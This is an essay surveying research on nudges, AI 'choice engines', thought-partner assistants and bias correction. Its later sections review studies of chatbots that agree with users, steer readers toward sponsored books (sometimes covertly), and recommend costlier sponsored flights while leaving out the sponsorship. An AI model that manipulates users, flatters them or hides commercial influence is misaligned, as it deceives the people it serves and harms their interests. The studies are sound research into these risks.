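Removing an option is harsher than nudging, so the removal rates don't apply directly to defaults. But the architects' advice followed the same pattern, which suggests their nudges would too. Professional designers have more data about their users, but their employers also have their own aims.

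More information can help choice architects respect other people's preferences, but it doesn't stop them from following their own. *Knowledge and Freedom* (Grossmann, 2024) reports experiments in which architects could impose on another person either a sure €15 or a lottery worth €16 on average, or let that person decide. Architects intervened over 60% less often when the person had full information about the lottery. In another version, the person was uninformed, but architects learned which option the person would have chosen with full information. They could have satisfied that preference perfectly by imposing that option, but their own preference influenced them about as much as the person's did. Architects also favored the sure sum. When both they and the chooser preferred it, they imposed it 79.6% of the time, but when both preferred the lottery, they imposed the lottery only 52.2%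 of the time.

Grossmann estimates that architects give their own preference a weight of about one third and the chooser's two thirds. That sounds modest, but it has a large effect when the chooser's preference is uncertain. Let *p* be the probability that the chooser prefers the sure sum. An architect who prefers it herself values the two options at

sure sum: 1/3 + (2/3)*p*

lottery: (2/3)(1 − *p*)

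The sure sum scores higher whenever *p* is above 1/4, so if she intervenes, she will impose the sure sum even on someone who has a 70% chance of preferring the lottery. A designer with the same weights who favours B would make B the default for users who probably want A.

### Users who push back

Some people turn down an option because of who is promoting it. Arad and Rubinstein (2018), in *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, asked 1,117 students to imagine a job that let them put up to 8% of their salary into a savings account with attractive interest. Some could sign up for an automatic 8% deduction. For others, the government had made this deduction the default, and they could opt out.

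| | Germany | Israel | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would sign up, with no government involvement | 74% | 79% | 78% |
| Would stay in, decision asked first | 55% | 68% | 65% |
| Would stay in, opinion of the policy asked first | 42% | 70% | 60% |

Defaults normally increase take-up, but here the default reduced it by 9 to 32 percentage points. Because the students were randomly assigned to groups, some of those who refused would probably have signed up if the government had not been involved, which means the nudge moved them to an option they themselves judged worse.

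The students only had to say what they would do, whereas real employees have to fill in a form to opt out, and many never get round to it. Arad and Rubinstein also note that an earlier study by Loewenstein and colleagues found no change in behaviour when people were told about a default. Fewer people would probably opt out in practice, although some of those who stayed would resent it.

Another experiment separated dislike of the method from doubts about whether it works. Students compared two ways of getting people to eat better in workplace cafeterias: green labels on healthy food and background music that works without people noticing. Between 55% and 67% preferred the labels even if they were less effective. Almost nobody objected to the goal. Worries about manipulation and about the government later steering more controversial choices best explained opposition to the music. In Israel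 and the United States, people objected less when an employer was responsible, so attitudes to a government nudge may not carry over to a company's assistant.

### Nudges or questions

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, the philosopher Philipp Koralus (2025) argues that AI makes outside control a much bigger problem. He accepts that people need help with the growing number of decisions they face, because without it they lose the ability to act effectively. But if an assistant steers them toward ends that somebody else has set, their judgements stop being their own. An assistant might play a part in nearly all their decisions, whereas a pension form covers only one.

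Personalisation also makes steering harder to challenge. People can argue in public about a warning that everyone sees on a sugary drink, but they have no shared experience to argue about when each person gets a different nudge. In *Brave new world?* (Sunstein, 2025), Sunstein also warns that AI "choice engines", which would help consumers overcome their mistakes, could themselves be biased or manipulative.

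Koralus gives the example of ordering dinner in a hurry. He would normally choose fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and still would if he thought it over. Then the app displays a banner about what is most popular today, he worries about missing out, and he orders that instead. The banner may be accurate and well meant, and it removes no options. But it has changed his choice for a reason he would reject on reflection.

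Koralus instead proposes an assistant that acts like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students consider the important questions but lets them reach their own answers. The aim is a judgement that no relevant question would change, which is close to a considered preference. Such an assistant might ask the laptop buyer how many years the machine has to last, and then accept either A or B. Koralus also wants users to own and control their assistants, keep their data private and choose between competing sets of questions.

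Sunstein's general answer to opponents of nudging is that "No website lacks a design." An online shop has to list some laptop first, and something has to happen when a user leaves a box blank. Responding to an earlier version of this argument, Koralus says that many ways of presenting a choice lead to roughly the same results, and that an arrangement nobody planned differs from one built to steer people. He points out that old cities have a layout even if no planner designed it.

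Sunstein is right that some influence is unavoidable, but this doesn't by itself justify choosing a presentation for its effect, such as preselecting option B for everyone. Expedia's random order also influenced clicks, but it didn't systematically favour the hotels that anyone wanted to sell.

But the same objection applies to Koralus's tutor. Somebody has to decide which questions are important, and, as Li found in simulated shops, one-sided questions can favour a sponsored product. Koralus recognises that questions can manipulate, and he requires the assistant itself to seek the truth. Users would find its truth-seeking as hard to check as a nudger's good intentions.

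Control over the assistant is easier to check, and Koralus and Sunstein are closer on this point than they seem. Koralus asks who would buy an agent that confronted them with gruesome warnings they disliked, and one possible answer is a smoker who is trying to quit. If users can choose a nudge, see when it operates and switch it off, it serves a goal they set themselves. They have also decided for themselves whether to have help choosing, which is a decision Sunstein wants to respect.

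## Correcting for biases in users' choices

A designer who wants to help users, whether with a nudge or a question, has to know when a user is making a mistake, and the user's choice often doesn't show this. Suppose an assistant offers two users a choice between a reward now, worth 6 to each of them, and a different reward later. The later reward is worth 10 to the first user, but this user has present bias, which means they give immediate rewards more weight than their own earlier or later judgement supports. The bias halves the value of anything that isn't immediate, so the later reward seems worth only 5 and they take the immediate one. The second user has no such bias, but the later reward is worth only 5 to them however carefully they think about it, so they also take the immediate one.

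| | User with present bias | User without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full value of the later reward | 10 | 5 |
| What it seems worth on the day | 5 | 5 |
| Choice on the day | 6 now | 6 now |
| Choice planned a week ahead | Later reward (5 against 3) | Sooner reward (6 against 5) |
| Effect of a switch to the later reward | +4 | −1 |

An assistant that saw only the choices on the day couldn't tell these users apart. If a share *q* of all users has the bias, switching everyone to the later reward changes their welfare on average by

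4*q* − (1 − *q*) = 5*q* − 1

The correction helps users on average once more than one in five of them has the bias. A company could therefore truthfully report this average benefit even if the correction overrides the real preferences of nearly four-fifths of its users.

Advance plans distinguish the two users. A week ahead, both rewards lie in the future, so the bias halves the value of both and the first user plans to wait. The second user still wants the sooner reward. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) describes the first user's pattern with money, in someone who prefers $5 today to $10 tomorrow but prefers $10 next Sunday to $5 the day before.

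Economists often model this by valuing a reward *r* that arrives after *t* days at βδ*ᵗr*, where δ is the ordinary discount for each day of delay and β is an extra discount on anything that isn't immediate. An assistant could estimate β by raising the later reward until the user is willing to wait. When choosing on the day, the first user needs a later reward of 12 to wait, because they discount it by half, to 6. When choosing a week ahead, they need only 6. If δ is 1, β is the ratio of the two amounts, 6/12, or 0.5. The second user's threshold is the same on both occasions, so their β is 1.

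Plans are fallible evidence. A user who planned to wait may take the money on the day because the car has broken down, which is a good reason rather than a bias. A plan also has authority only if the user who made it and the later self who breaks it share an interest. Sunstein considers somebody who regards next year's self as a different person who deserves less attention. He answers that rational people should add up their well-being over their whole lives, but he presents this as a judgement he accepts, without trying to prove it.

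### The inversion problem

Kleinberg and colleagues use the term "inversion problem" for any task of inferring a mental state, such as a preference, from behaviour that reflects it imperfectly. They compare it to sonar. A submarine's instruments record only how long an echo takes to return, and converting that time into a distance requires a model of how sound travels in water. Designers tend to leave out a comparable model when they infer preferences from clicks and purchases, because these seem not to need one.

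Their example is a "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks the kitchen. The owner can't resist Doritos and has always bought small bags to avoid eating too many. The pantry has no way to detect that the small bags were an advance plan. It registers that Doritos disappear quickly, so it orders larger bags, and then more of them. Its predictions of what the owner will eat are excellent, and more data would improve them while making the owner worse off.

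*Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) describes a case where an algorithm could misjudge preferences in either direction. Workers save more when the deductions come out of future pay rises than when they reduce current pay. An algorithm trained on workers offered the first plan would infer that people like to save, and one trained on workers offered the second would infer that they don't, although both groups may have the same preferences.

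Besides plans, three kinds of evidence can help correct for these biases. The first is less automatic behaviour, such as reading an article to the end instead of just clicking on it. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an audit of two Facebook algorithms. The algorithm that ranks posts learns from quick reactions, and it placed posts by friends of a different race or religion from the user lower, even after accounting for the user's interest in the content. The algorithm that suggests new friends learns from more deliberate choices and didn't show this pattern.

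Surveys are another source of evidence. In the same audit, users said they valued posts from both groups of friends equally. People may give that answer because it is respectable, but a laboratory experiment supported it, since time pressure seemed to increase the bias. A company doesn't need to survey everybody. If a small sample shows that 50-year-olds regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week and 18-year-old athletes don't, the company can set the pantry to treat the two groups differently. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because some 50-year-olds have no regrets, and the rule would override their choices just as a general correction overrides the second user's.

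Researchers can also interrupt a habit and see whether it returns. Morewedge and colleagues cite an experiment that paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Afterwards they used Facebook 22% less than before and reported feeling better, which suggests that some of their earlier use was habit. They may also have learned something about life without Facebook that they couldn't have known beforehand. In that case, their earlier use wasn't a mistake by the standard of the considered preference, which excludes hindsight.

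What people say they want is also imperfect evidence of their preferences. According to Morewedge and colleagues, Netflix users fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones. The watch list is an advance plan, so by the logic of the two rewards, the highbrow films should be the considered choice. But adding a film to a list takes little effort, and some people may list films because they would like to be the sort of person who watches them.

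Kleinberg and colleagues don't expect a complete solution, but they think partial ones are worth having. Search engines improved once their designers allowed for people's tendency to click on whatever is at the top. A pantry that restocked vegetables with confidence but treated Doritos as a doubtful case would be better than the one in the example.

### Sunstein's choice engines

In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), Sunstein proposes "choice engines", which ask people about themselves and their preferences and then recommend one or more options. His fuller account in *Brave new world?* gives the example of a buyer who wants a laptop that costs under $1,200, weighs less than three pounds and has eight hours of battery life. Unlike a familiar page with filters, the engine would also correct for missing information and for biases such as present bias, unrealistic optimism and limited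 attention. These cause what Sunstein calls "internalities", the costs that people impose on their future selves.

His main example is buying a car. One study he cites found that buyers give a dollar of future fuel costs, already discounted at 4%, only as much weight as 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. Suppose an efficient car costs $2,000 more than a rival but saves $5,000 in fuel after the same discounting. Even a buyer at the top of that range would value the fuel saving at only $1,950, so they would buy the cheaper car and miss out on a net saving of $3,000. A choice engine would recommend the efficient car, or at least show when each cost is due.

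Sunstein acknowledges that the evidence for the bias is mixed. Other studies find that buyers respond strongly to petrol prices when they choose a car, or that better information about fuel economy doesn't change what they buy. A buyer who would pay more than $3,000 to avoid how the efficient car drives also makes the same purchase as one who ignored fuel costs. The engine has the inversion problem too, and it can correct the right people only if it has something like the evidence in the previous section.

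Sunstein also wants choice engines to be personalized. He cites research on calorie labels, which seem to affect people with good self-control more than the people they are meant to help. Everyone sees the same label, whereas an engine could leave people with good self-control alone.

How much freedom users keep depends on the engine's design. A mild engine might label cars "Good", "Better" and "Best" and show the rest on request. A moderate one puts obstacles before choices it classifies as bad, such as extra clicks or a confirmation message. A highly paternalistic engine forbids those choices or makes them extremely difficult. Sunstein insists on a high degree of freedom because people care about different things. He would also let users decide whether the engine counts harm to others, for example by adding the cost of a car's carbon emissions to its price.

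In *Liberal AI* (2026), Sunstein connects the proposal to John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who defended freedom of choice partly by arguing that individuals know their own circumstances best. He argues that an engine can give individuals knowledge they lack while respecting their autonomy and dignity.

Sunstein concedes that choice engines might be too coarse to fit the person using them, and that they might have biases of their own, including ones that no human has. They could also serve the interests of whoever built them. In 2024 he asked ChatGPT for a guide to manipulating people into buying an expensive car. The answer included advice to show even more expensive cars first as an anchor and to add a decoy to the range, along with remarks about ethics. He wants consumer protection law to cover such engines, with rules against hidden fees and against offering options that are clearly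 worse than others. Those rules would be better at stopping an engine from selling a bad product than at stopping it from mistaking a user's preference for a bias.

### A partner in thinking

Ludwig and colleagues propose an AI "thought partner" that makes no recommendation but can work on the user's reasoning in three ways.

An assistant can explain what the options are. In New York City, 47% of people who received a court summons for a minor offence failed to appear. When researchers redesigned the form to make the time and place easy to find, the rate fell by 7 percentage points, so some of the people who missed court had not chosen to skip it. Ludwig and colleagues found that a language model could rewrite the old form clearly in seconds, and it did the same for two confusing credit card offers. They expect this to work better than fixed disclosure rules, because software that reads the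 whole document can find a fee that a company has hidden in a new place.

The assistant can also supply predictions. People choosing a savings rate or a mortgage need to estimate their risk of losing their job or falling ill, and they do this poorly. They also misjudge their own future tastes. For example, they buy more convertibles on hot days.

Finally, it can point out psychological traps. In a classic experiment, students imagined running an airline that had spent $9 million of a $10 million budget on a plane that radar can't detect. A rival then brought out a better and cheaper one. When asked whether to spend the last million, 85% said yes, but most students who weren't told about the earlier spending said no. The money already spent is a sunk cost, which the company can't recover whatever it does next. When Ludwig and colleagues gave the problem to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it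 recommended ignoring that money and considering what the next million would buy. They didn't test whether students would take the advice.

A thought partner has an advantage with the two users who take the 6, because it doesn't have to determine which of them is biased, as a choice engine must before it recommends anything. It can tell both users that the later reward is larger and that people often regret choices like theirs, and ask whether they would have planned this a week ago. The second user can answer yes and take the 6, while the first has a chance to reconsider.

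But the first user may see the point and still take the 6, because knowing about a temptation doesn't remove it. Ross, So and Lo (2026) note in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* that warning people about anchoring does little to prevent it. For such a user, an offer a week ahead to lock in the later reward would help more than a good explanation on the day.

In Save More Tomorrow, the programme that inspired Ludwig and colleagues, workers discussed retirement saving with a consultant and could commit part of their future pay rises to it. Of the 315 employees approached, 286 wanted the help. Those who met the consultant made different choices, which a single default would have hidden: 28% raised their saving at once, 56% chose to start with their next pay rise and 16% made no increase.

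### When a choice survives new framings

Ludwig and colleagues would judge whether a thought partner works by using their test of whether extra information and suggestions change people's minds. They would add new wording and persuasive arguments to the test. If a person's choice stays the same throughout, they would in some circumstances accept it as the considered one, though they call the test imperfect.

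Checking whether a choice changes when the options are reworded can miss a harmful bias, and it can also flag a choice that does little harm. The first user takes 6 now over 10 later whether the assistant describes the later reward as "10 next month" or "4 more if you wait", because they value that reward at half its size, or 5. Even a pitch that made it seem 10% more valuable would raise it only to 5.5. The choice is stable, but it loses the user 4. Instability can be a sign that two options are nearly as good as each other. The laptop buyer who narrowly prefers A to B may switch whenever a question brings battery life to mind, but whichever laptop they buy, they lose at most 0.2 by their original weights.

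A choice may also be stable because of a false belief that none of the framings corrects. If every version of the page repeats the maker's false claim about A's battery, the buyer will keep choosing A. Or the assistant may have persuaded the user so thoroughly that later arguments have no effect. We can't tell from stability alone whether a choice came from one of these causes or from good reflection.

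The test is more useful when its designers have a particular mistake in mind. Moving the same two rewards a week into the future exposes present bias where rewording doesn't, and hiding the earlier spending exposes the sunk-cost error. Ludwig and colleagues similarly suggest using what psychologists know about biases to predict where choices are unreliable. The test therefore depends on a good list of possible mistakes, and it would miss a bias nobody has thought of.

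### Investors and their software

Software has been used to try to correct biases in investing for longer than in any other area, partly because some investing mistakes are easy to measure. One is the disposition effect, the tendency to sell too early when an investment has gained value and to hold on when it has lost value. If an investor owns two shares with the same prospects, both worth $100 today, and bought one for $80 and the other for $120, the purchase prices don't affect the future value of either share. An investor with this bias would still sell the first and keep the second.

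Robo-advisers were an early remedy for investors' biases. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (2019), D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi found that one such tool reduced but didn't eliminate the disposition effect among investors who adopted it. Ross and colleagues note that this kind of software gives generic recommendations and can't discuss an investor's own misconceptions. It can therefore correct a portfolio without changing the investor's reasoning.

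Chatbots can hold that discussion, so Ross and colleagues tested whether they change investors' minds. American adults with full-time jobs rated their agreement with ten common misconceptions, such as that past performance predicts markets, from −100 (strongly disagree) to +100. The study then focused on the misconception each person believed most. A conversation with GPT-4o, instructed to correct the belief, lowered agreement by about 30 points more than a similar conversation did for a neutral opinion. People mostly ended up unsure rather than convinced of the opposite, and the change was still there ten days later among those who came back.

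A second study varied what the software was supposed to do.

| What participants did | Change in belief, compared with an unrelated task | Share who became more convinced |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated task | – | 10.8% |
| Wrote down their own reasons | None detectable | About 20% |
| Got a response from a chatbot told only to discuss the belief | None detectable | 27.6% |
| Talked with a chatbot told to correct it | 49 points less agreement | No detectable increase |

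When researchers repeatedly asked GPT-4o about these misconceptions, it agreed with several of them on average, so the chatbot probably endorsed some participants' mistakes. Ross and colleagues conclude that financial chatbots may make misconceptions worse if they aren't instructed to correct them.

The groups in the table aren't fully comparable. Only the correcting chatbot held a conversation over several turns, so the length of the conversation may explain part of its advantage. The researchers also removed participants for off-topic messages, but only from that group. It kept 76% of its members, while the other groups kept at least 95%, and people who engage with a chatbot are probably easier for it to persuade. The 49-point difference is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but the true effect may be smaller. The researchers also measured only stated beliefs and didn't check whether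 participants invested differently.

The correcting chatbot had another advantage that assistants usually lack. Finance professors had supplied the reasons why each belief was wrong, so the chatbot didn't have to infer whether the participant was mistaken.

### Does AI advice add biases of its own?

Ordinary chatbots have no such instruction, and they tend to agree with their users. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested how this affects decisions. They gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30 that included saving, forecasting, investing and sharing money. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first spent about three minutes with a chatbot.

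The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it favoured the user's leaning. Its advice still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed expected such advice to push them further apart. A version instructed to be more agreeable had a smaller effect, but still left people no further apart than no advice did.

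Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something from the chatbot and allowed for its flattery. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations, a small but real correction of mistakes. The convergence was larger in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts and among people who use AI at least weekly.

For tasks without a correct answer, convergence is harder to interpret. One task asked what payment today would be worth as much as $100 in six months. If answers had a standard deviation of $20, the effect would bring the patient and impatient groups about $4.40 closer. Present bias makes people too impatient, so correcting it should move only the members of the impatient group who have the bias. A narrower gap is equally consistent with patient people becoming less patient, or with advice that moves everyone toward the average. Participants also became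 more confident that they had chosen well, but so might users who had just given up a real preference.

Ross and colleagues found that discussing a belief strengthened it for some people, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann found that a discussion drew people away from their leanings. Both results can be right. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants exchanged about nine messages with the chatbot on an unfamiliar problem, while Ross and colleagues' participants got a response about the misconception they held most firmly. Ross and colleagues also found no change on average, which can happen when some people move further toward their belief and others move away.

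An assistant can bias users' choices through wording alone. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), people chose between options described by a chatbot. When the chatbot presented one college as the status quo, the share who picked that college rose from 53% to 70%. A similar framing made no difference when people chose between investments with different risks.

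Models also have biases in how they judge the world. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) describes a way to measure one of them. A model is given 40 values of a random series and forecasts the next ones, and the forecasts show how strongly it expects a high value to persist. Suppose the average is 0 and the latest value is 10. If a fifth of any deviation from the average carries over to the next period, the right forecast is 2. A model that predicts 6 expects three-fifths to carry over, and as an adviser it would overestimate how much of a good quarter's gains will last.

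The disposition effect, the tendency to sell winning investments too early and hold losing ones too long, matters most when the software acts alone. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) put AI agents into simulated markets and found this bias in their trades. The effect remained after the analysis accounted for the agents' price expectations, so a belief that winners would fall, which would be an unbiased reason to sell them, did not fully explain it. An investor who hands trading over to software to avoid this bias could therefore find it in the software's trades too.

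An assistant's advice may not reflect the choices it would make alone. In the lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues, the chatbot gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials when asked to decide by itself. In conversation, it suggested giving only £36.70 on average, because it adapted to the participants. This adaptation protected them from the model's extreme generosity, but it might also lead an assistant that reasons perfectly about delayed rewards when tested alone to go along with an impatient user.

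### Who gets practice at judging

Brendan McCord argues in the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* that if a choice engine overcame all this and corrected only real mistakes, its success would be the danger. He relies on a different part of Mill, who wrote that our mental and moral powers are "improved only by being used". Someone who accepts the engine's recommendation may get a better car, but she hasn't weighed the trade-offs or asked herself what she cares about. After ten years of this, McCord argues, she can still reject any recommendation but no longer has the judgement that would make rejecting it meaningful. As her judgement weakens, it also becomes more sensible for her to defer to the engine.

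He also asks who decides what counts as a bias. If the engine does, it judges its users by a standard it set itself, and they experience its corrections as self-improvement. The second user might come to agree that taking the 6 is impatience if told so often enough.

Ludwig and colleagues reply to the first point that algorithms can train judgement as well as replace it. They cite Becoming a Man, a programme in Chicago where young men met weekly to discuss examples of biased thinking from their own lives. In two randomised trials, it reduced arrests for violent crime by 45% to 50%. A later programme for the city's police added a simulator that puts officers in ambiguous situations and gives feedback on their decisions. In a trial with 2,070 officers, the training reduced non-lethal use of force by 23%. These results show that people can learn to reason better with enough practice, but not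 what software can do without people, because human facilitators ran the first programme and the simulator was only part of the second.

Ludwig and colleagues also treat how much thinking a user hands over as a design choice. They see a trade-off between saving effort and keeping people in charge, and few people would want to exercise their judgement on every phone contract. This only partly answers McCord. It supports assistants that train people or explain things to them, but an engine that only names the best car gives its user no practice in judgement, however good the recommendation.

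The best available answer to the question of who defines a bias is to take the standard from the user. When the first user's plan from last week conflicts with today's choice, the assistant can point out the conflict without a theory of what a rational person would want. It has no such conflict to show the second user, whose plan and choice agree. The user's plan is also a weaker safeguard once the assistant has helped write it.

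Training shoppers may also be harder than training police officers, because practice works only with feedback. An officer in the simulator learns within minutes what went wrong, while someone who buys the cheaper car never sees what the other one would have cost in petrol over ten years. An assistant could keep track of that cost and show it to the owner before the next purchase.

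## Assistants that serve sellers

Choice engines and thought partners both depend on a designer who wants to help the user. Suppose the laptop shop earns $50 when it sells B and $30 when it sells A. It still wants a useful assistant, because shoppers who feel badly served won't come back. But whenever a shopper might choose either laptop, the shop would rather sell B.

### How a commercial aim gets in

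The simplest way for a company to steer its chatbot towards a product is to instruct it in the system prompt, a text that the model reads before the user's first message and that users normally never see. A single sentence in that prompt asking the model to favour B may be enough.

Training can have the same effect without any instruction. Suppose the shop trains its assistant by rewarding it for the commission from its conversations. After an even-handed answer, 60 of 100 shoppers buy A and 40 buy B, which earns 60 × $30 + 40 × $50 = $3,800. After an answer that dwells on A's weaker battery, 40 buy A and 60 buy B, which earns $4,200. Training will favour the second answer, and anyone who inspects the system prompt will find nothing about B.

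Advertisers can also pay for a place near an assistant's answer. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), ChatGPT may show ads below its responses for eligible users on the Free and Go plans, while Google can place ads above or below its AI Overviews and, in some markets, inside them. Anthropic has said that Claude will stay free of ads and that advertisers won't influence its responses.

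Agents come across ads in a less visible place, the results returned by outside tools such as a shop's search function. They often call these tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of advertising on 579, or 0.57%, of the 101,363 openly accessible MCP servers searched in November 2026. That count is a lower bound, because many more servers require a login. Queries about the same subject returned substantially different ads when they expressed an intention to buy. Only 9.3% of the ads were explicitly labelled as sponsored. The label is part of the text returned to the model, so the user learns of it only if the model passes it on.

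Even without paying anyone, sellers can write their product pages to influence the model. An assistant can also serve a commercial aim through the questions it asks, without changing its recommendation, as Li's simulated shops showed.

### Two thousand readers and a chatbot

The best evidence on how these aims affect people comes from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks to each pick one from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles, with an average price of $7.40. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books each person saw to be sponsored, so someone who ignored sponsorship would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

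One group used an ordinary search page with two sponsored books at the top of every ten. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both since superseded. The chatbot showed five books at a time, one of them sponsored. In one chat group, the sponsored book came first, but the chatbot described all five neutrally. In the other three, the chatbot was told to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. One of these three groups also saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and in another the chatbot was told to hide what it was doing.

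| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself, and the gap between search and neutral chat could easily be due to chance. Persuasion had a large effect, raising the share of people who chose sponsored books by 34.4 percentage points. If it steered nobody away from those books, it changed the choice of about 47% of the people who would otherwise have chosen something else, who made up 73.2% of the total. The five models did not differ significantly.

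For the detection score, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books they thought the system had favoured. The score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. Most participants reported no bias. In the group that faced open persuasion without labels, 22.3% reported one, and they were usually right about which books the system favoured.

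The chatbots seldom made false claims, and these were only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of the others. But descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average, almost always used superlatives or emotional language, and often tied the books to tastes the reader had mentioned. The other books got caveats or a flat line that read like a genre label. Readers were most likely to take the sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot had described the alternatives unfavorably. Salvi and colleagues didn't vary these tactics experimentally, so the chatbots may also have used them more with readers who were easy to persuade.

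### Did the readers want something different?

After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept it, with no statistically significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots "generated genuine conviction", because people who had merely given in to pressure would have taken the dollar.

The dollar test can't support so strong a conclusion, because it registers a loss only when the book's value falls from above $1 to below it. Someone who valued the book she would have picked at 90 cents and the promoted one at 10 cents would take the dollar either way, and someone who valued them at $1.80 and $1.10 would keep the book either way. About two-thirds of participants took the dollar, so for most people the test shows only that they valued the book at less than $1. With about 400 people in each group,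 the study could also have missed a six-point difference between two groups.

Even if the readers valued the promoted books as much as the ones they gave up, that wouldn't show that their preferences had changed. All five books on the screen matched the reader's request, so many people may have been nearly indifferent among them, like the laptop buyer whose scores for A and B differ by 0.2. A chatbot could steer such a reader without changing her tastes, and she would lose little. Alternatively, her beliefs about the books may have changed while her tastes stayed the same. A reader who wants a slow, literary mystery and is told at length that one book is exactly that, while another "may not be for everyone", has learned something about the books, true or false. Much of what the chatbots wrote described the books in this way.

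The study did not measure what each person wanted beforehand. The random assignment shows that persuasion changed choices on average, but not whose choices it changed or what those people gave up. Participants could have rated a set of books from neutral descriptions before the chat and again a few weeks later. If a reader's later ratings showed that they cared more about pace, for example, than before the chat, even in books that no chatbot had discussed, their preference would have changed.

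The researchers then told everyone about the sponsorship and offered the dollar again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, by 3.2 in the neutral chat group and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 in the search group. In the persuasion groups, roughly one in seven of the people who had kept their book now gave it up. By the standard that people should be better off in their own judgment, these readers withdrew their approval once they knew how they had come to choose. Some may have been reacting to the deception without changing their opinion of the book. Most people who had kept their book still did, but that is weak evidence that it suited them, since they had learned who promoted the book and nothing new about its contents.

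Participants chose a book expecting to receive it, but because of a problem after the data were collected, they got its price in cash instead. Real advertisers would match books to readers rather than sponsor them at random, which might make persuasion more effective. However, people may choose a $1,000 laptop more carefully than a free book.

### Whose side the model takes

Salvi and colleagues told their chatbots to persuade. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models a milder instruction. They set up 23 models as flight-booking assistants, with a system prompt that suggested, but did not order, giving priority to certain airlines that paid commission. When a user asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and an unsponsored one that cost little more than half as much.

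Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it 64% of the time to users whose messages suggested a well-paid job and 49% of the time to poorer users. When the user could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models still recommended the expensive one 21% of the time.

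*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that the models were simply following instructions, as we want them to, and that the results don't show that ChatGPT or Grok steers real travellers. It adds that the cheapest flight isn't always the best and that richer travellers may willingly pay more for a better airline. The objection is right about deployed products. But a company that wanted to steer travellers would write this kind of instruction, so it matters to them how readily a model follows it. The instruction also left room for judgement, which the models used very differently.

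In a follow-up test, Wu and colleagues gave the models the user's wealth and the size of the commission, which was 1%, 10% or 20% of the fare. They measured the cost of a ticket to the user as its price divided by the user's wealth, so paying $400 extra takes a fifth of the wealth of a user with $2,000 but only 0.2% for a user with $200,000. Most models recommended the sponsored flight less often when it would cost the user more by this measure. Their response to the commission rate was less consistent. The models seem to have had a general tendency to favour sponsors, which was weaker when the user stood to lose more and depended little on how much the company would earn. However, some models recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could not have raised the rate much.

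In another experiment, the user asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up a sponsored alternative every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in 81% to 94% of cases, depending on the type of user and whether the model reasoned first. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus left it out in at least 95% of cases, although it had recommended sponsored flights comparatively rarely in the first experiment and almost never praised them above the flight the user wanted.

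Wu and colleagues tried to reduce sponsored recommendations by telling models whom to serve. Many models recommended fewer sponsored flights when told to act only in the customer's interest. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended more of them whichever side they were told to take, often over 90%. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended reasoning recommended far fewer even when told to serve the company. Assigning a role can also create the bias. Li cites an experiment in which Davood Wadi and Yu Ma varied whom a shopping agent worked for. The paper's title states the finding: "Role Assignment Induces Sponsorship Bias in LLM Recommenders".

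*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated such experiments on twelve models and found that a user's short request for a table removed the bias toward sponsored products in all of them. The exception was harmful products, such as the predatory loans that GPT-5.1 recommended in 71% of Wu and colleagues' trials. The request takes little effort, but people will make it only if they suspect a problem, and most of Salvi and colleagues' readers did not.

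### Sellers who write for the agent

If an agent does the shopping, a seller has to persuade the agent. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much a sentence on a product page is worth. They showed models two equally good products, added a sentence to one of them, such as a claim about its popularity, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. If that happens when the price of a $100 pair of headphones reaches $112, the sentence is worth 12% of the original price.

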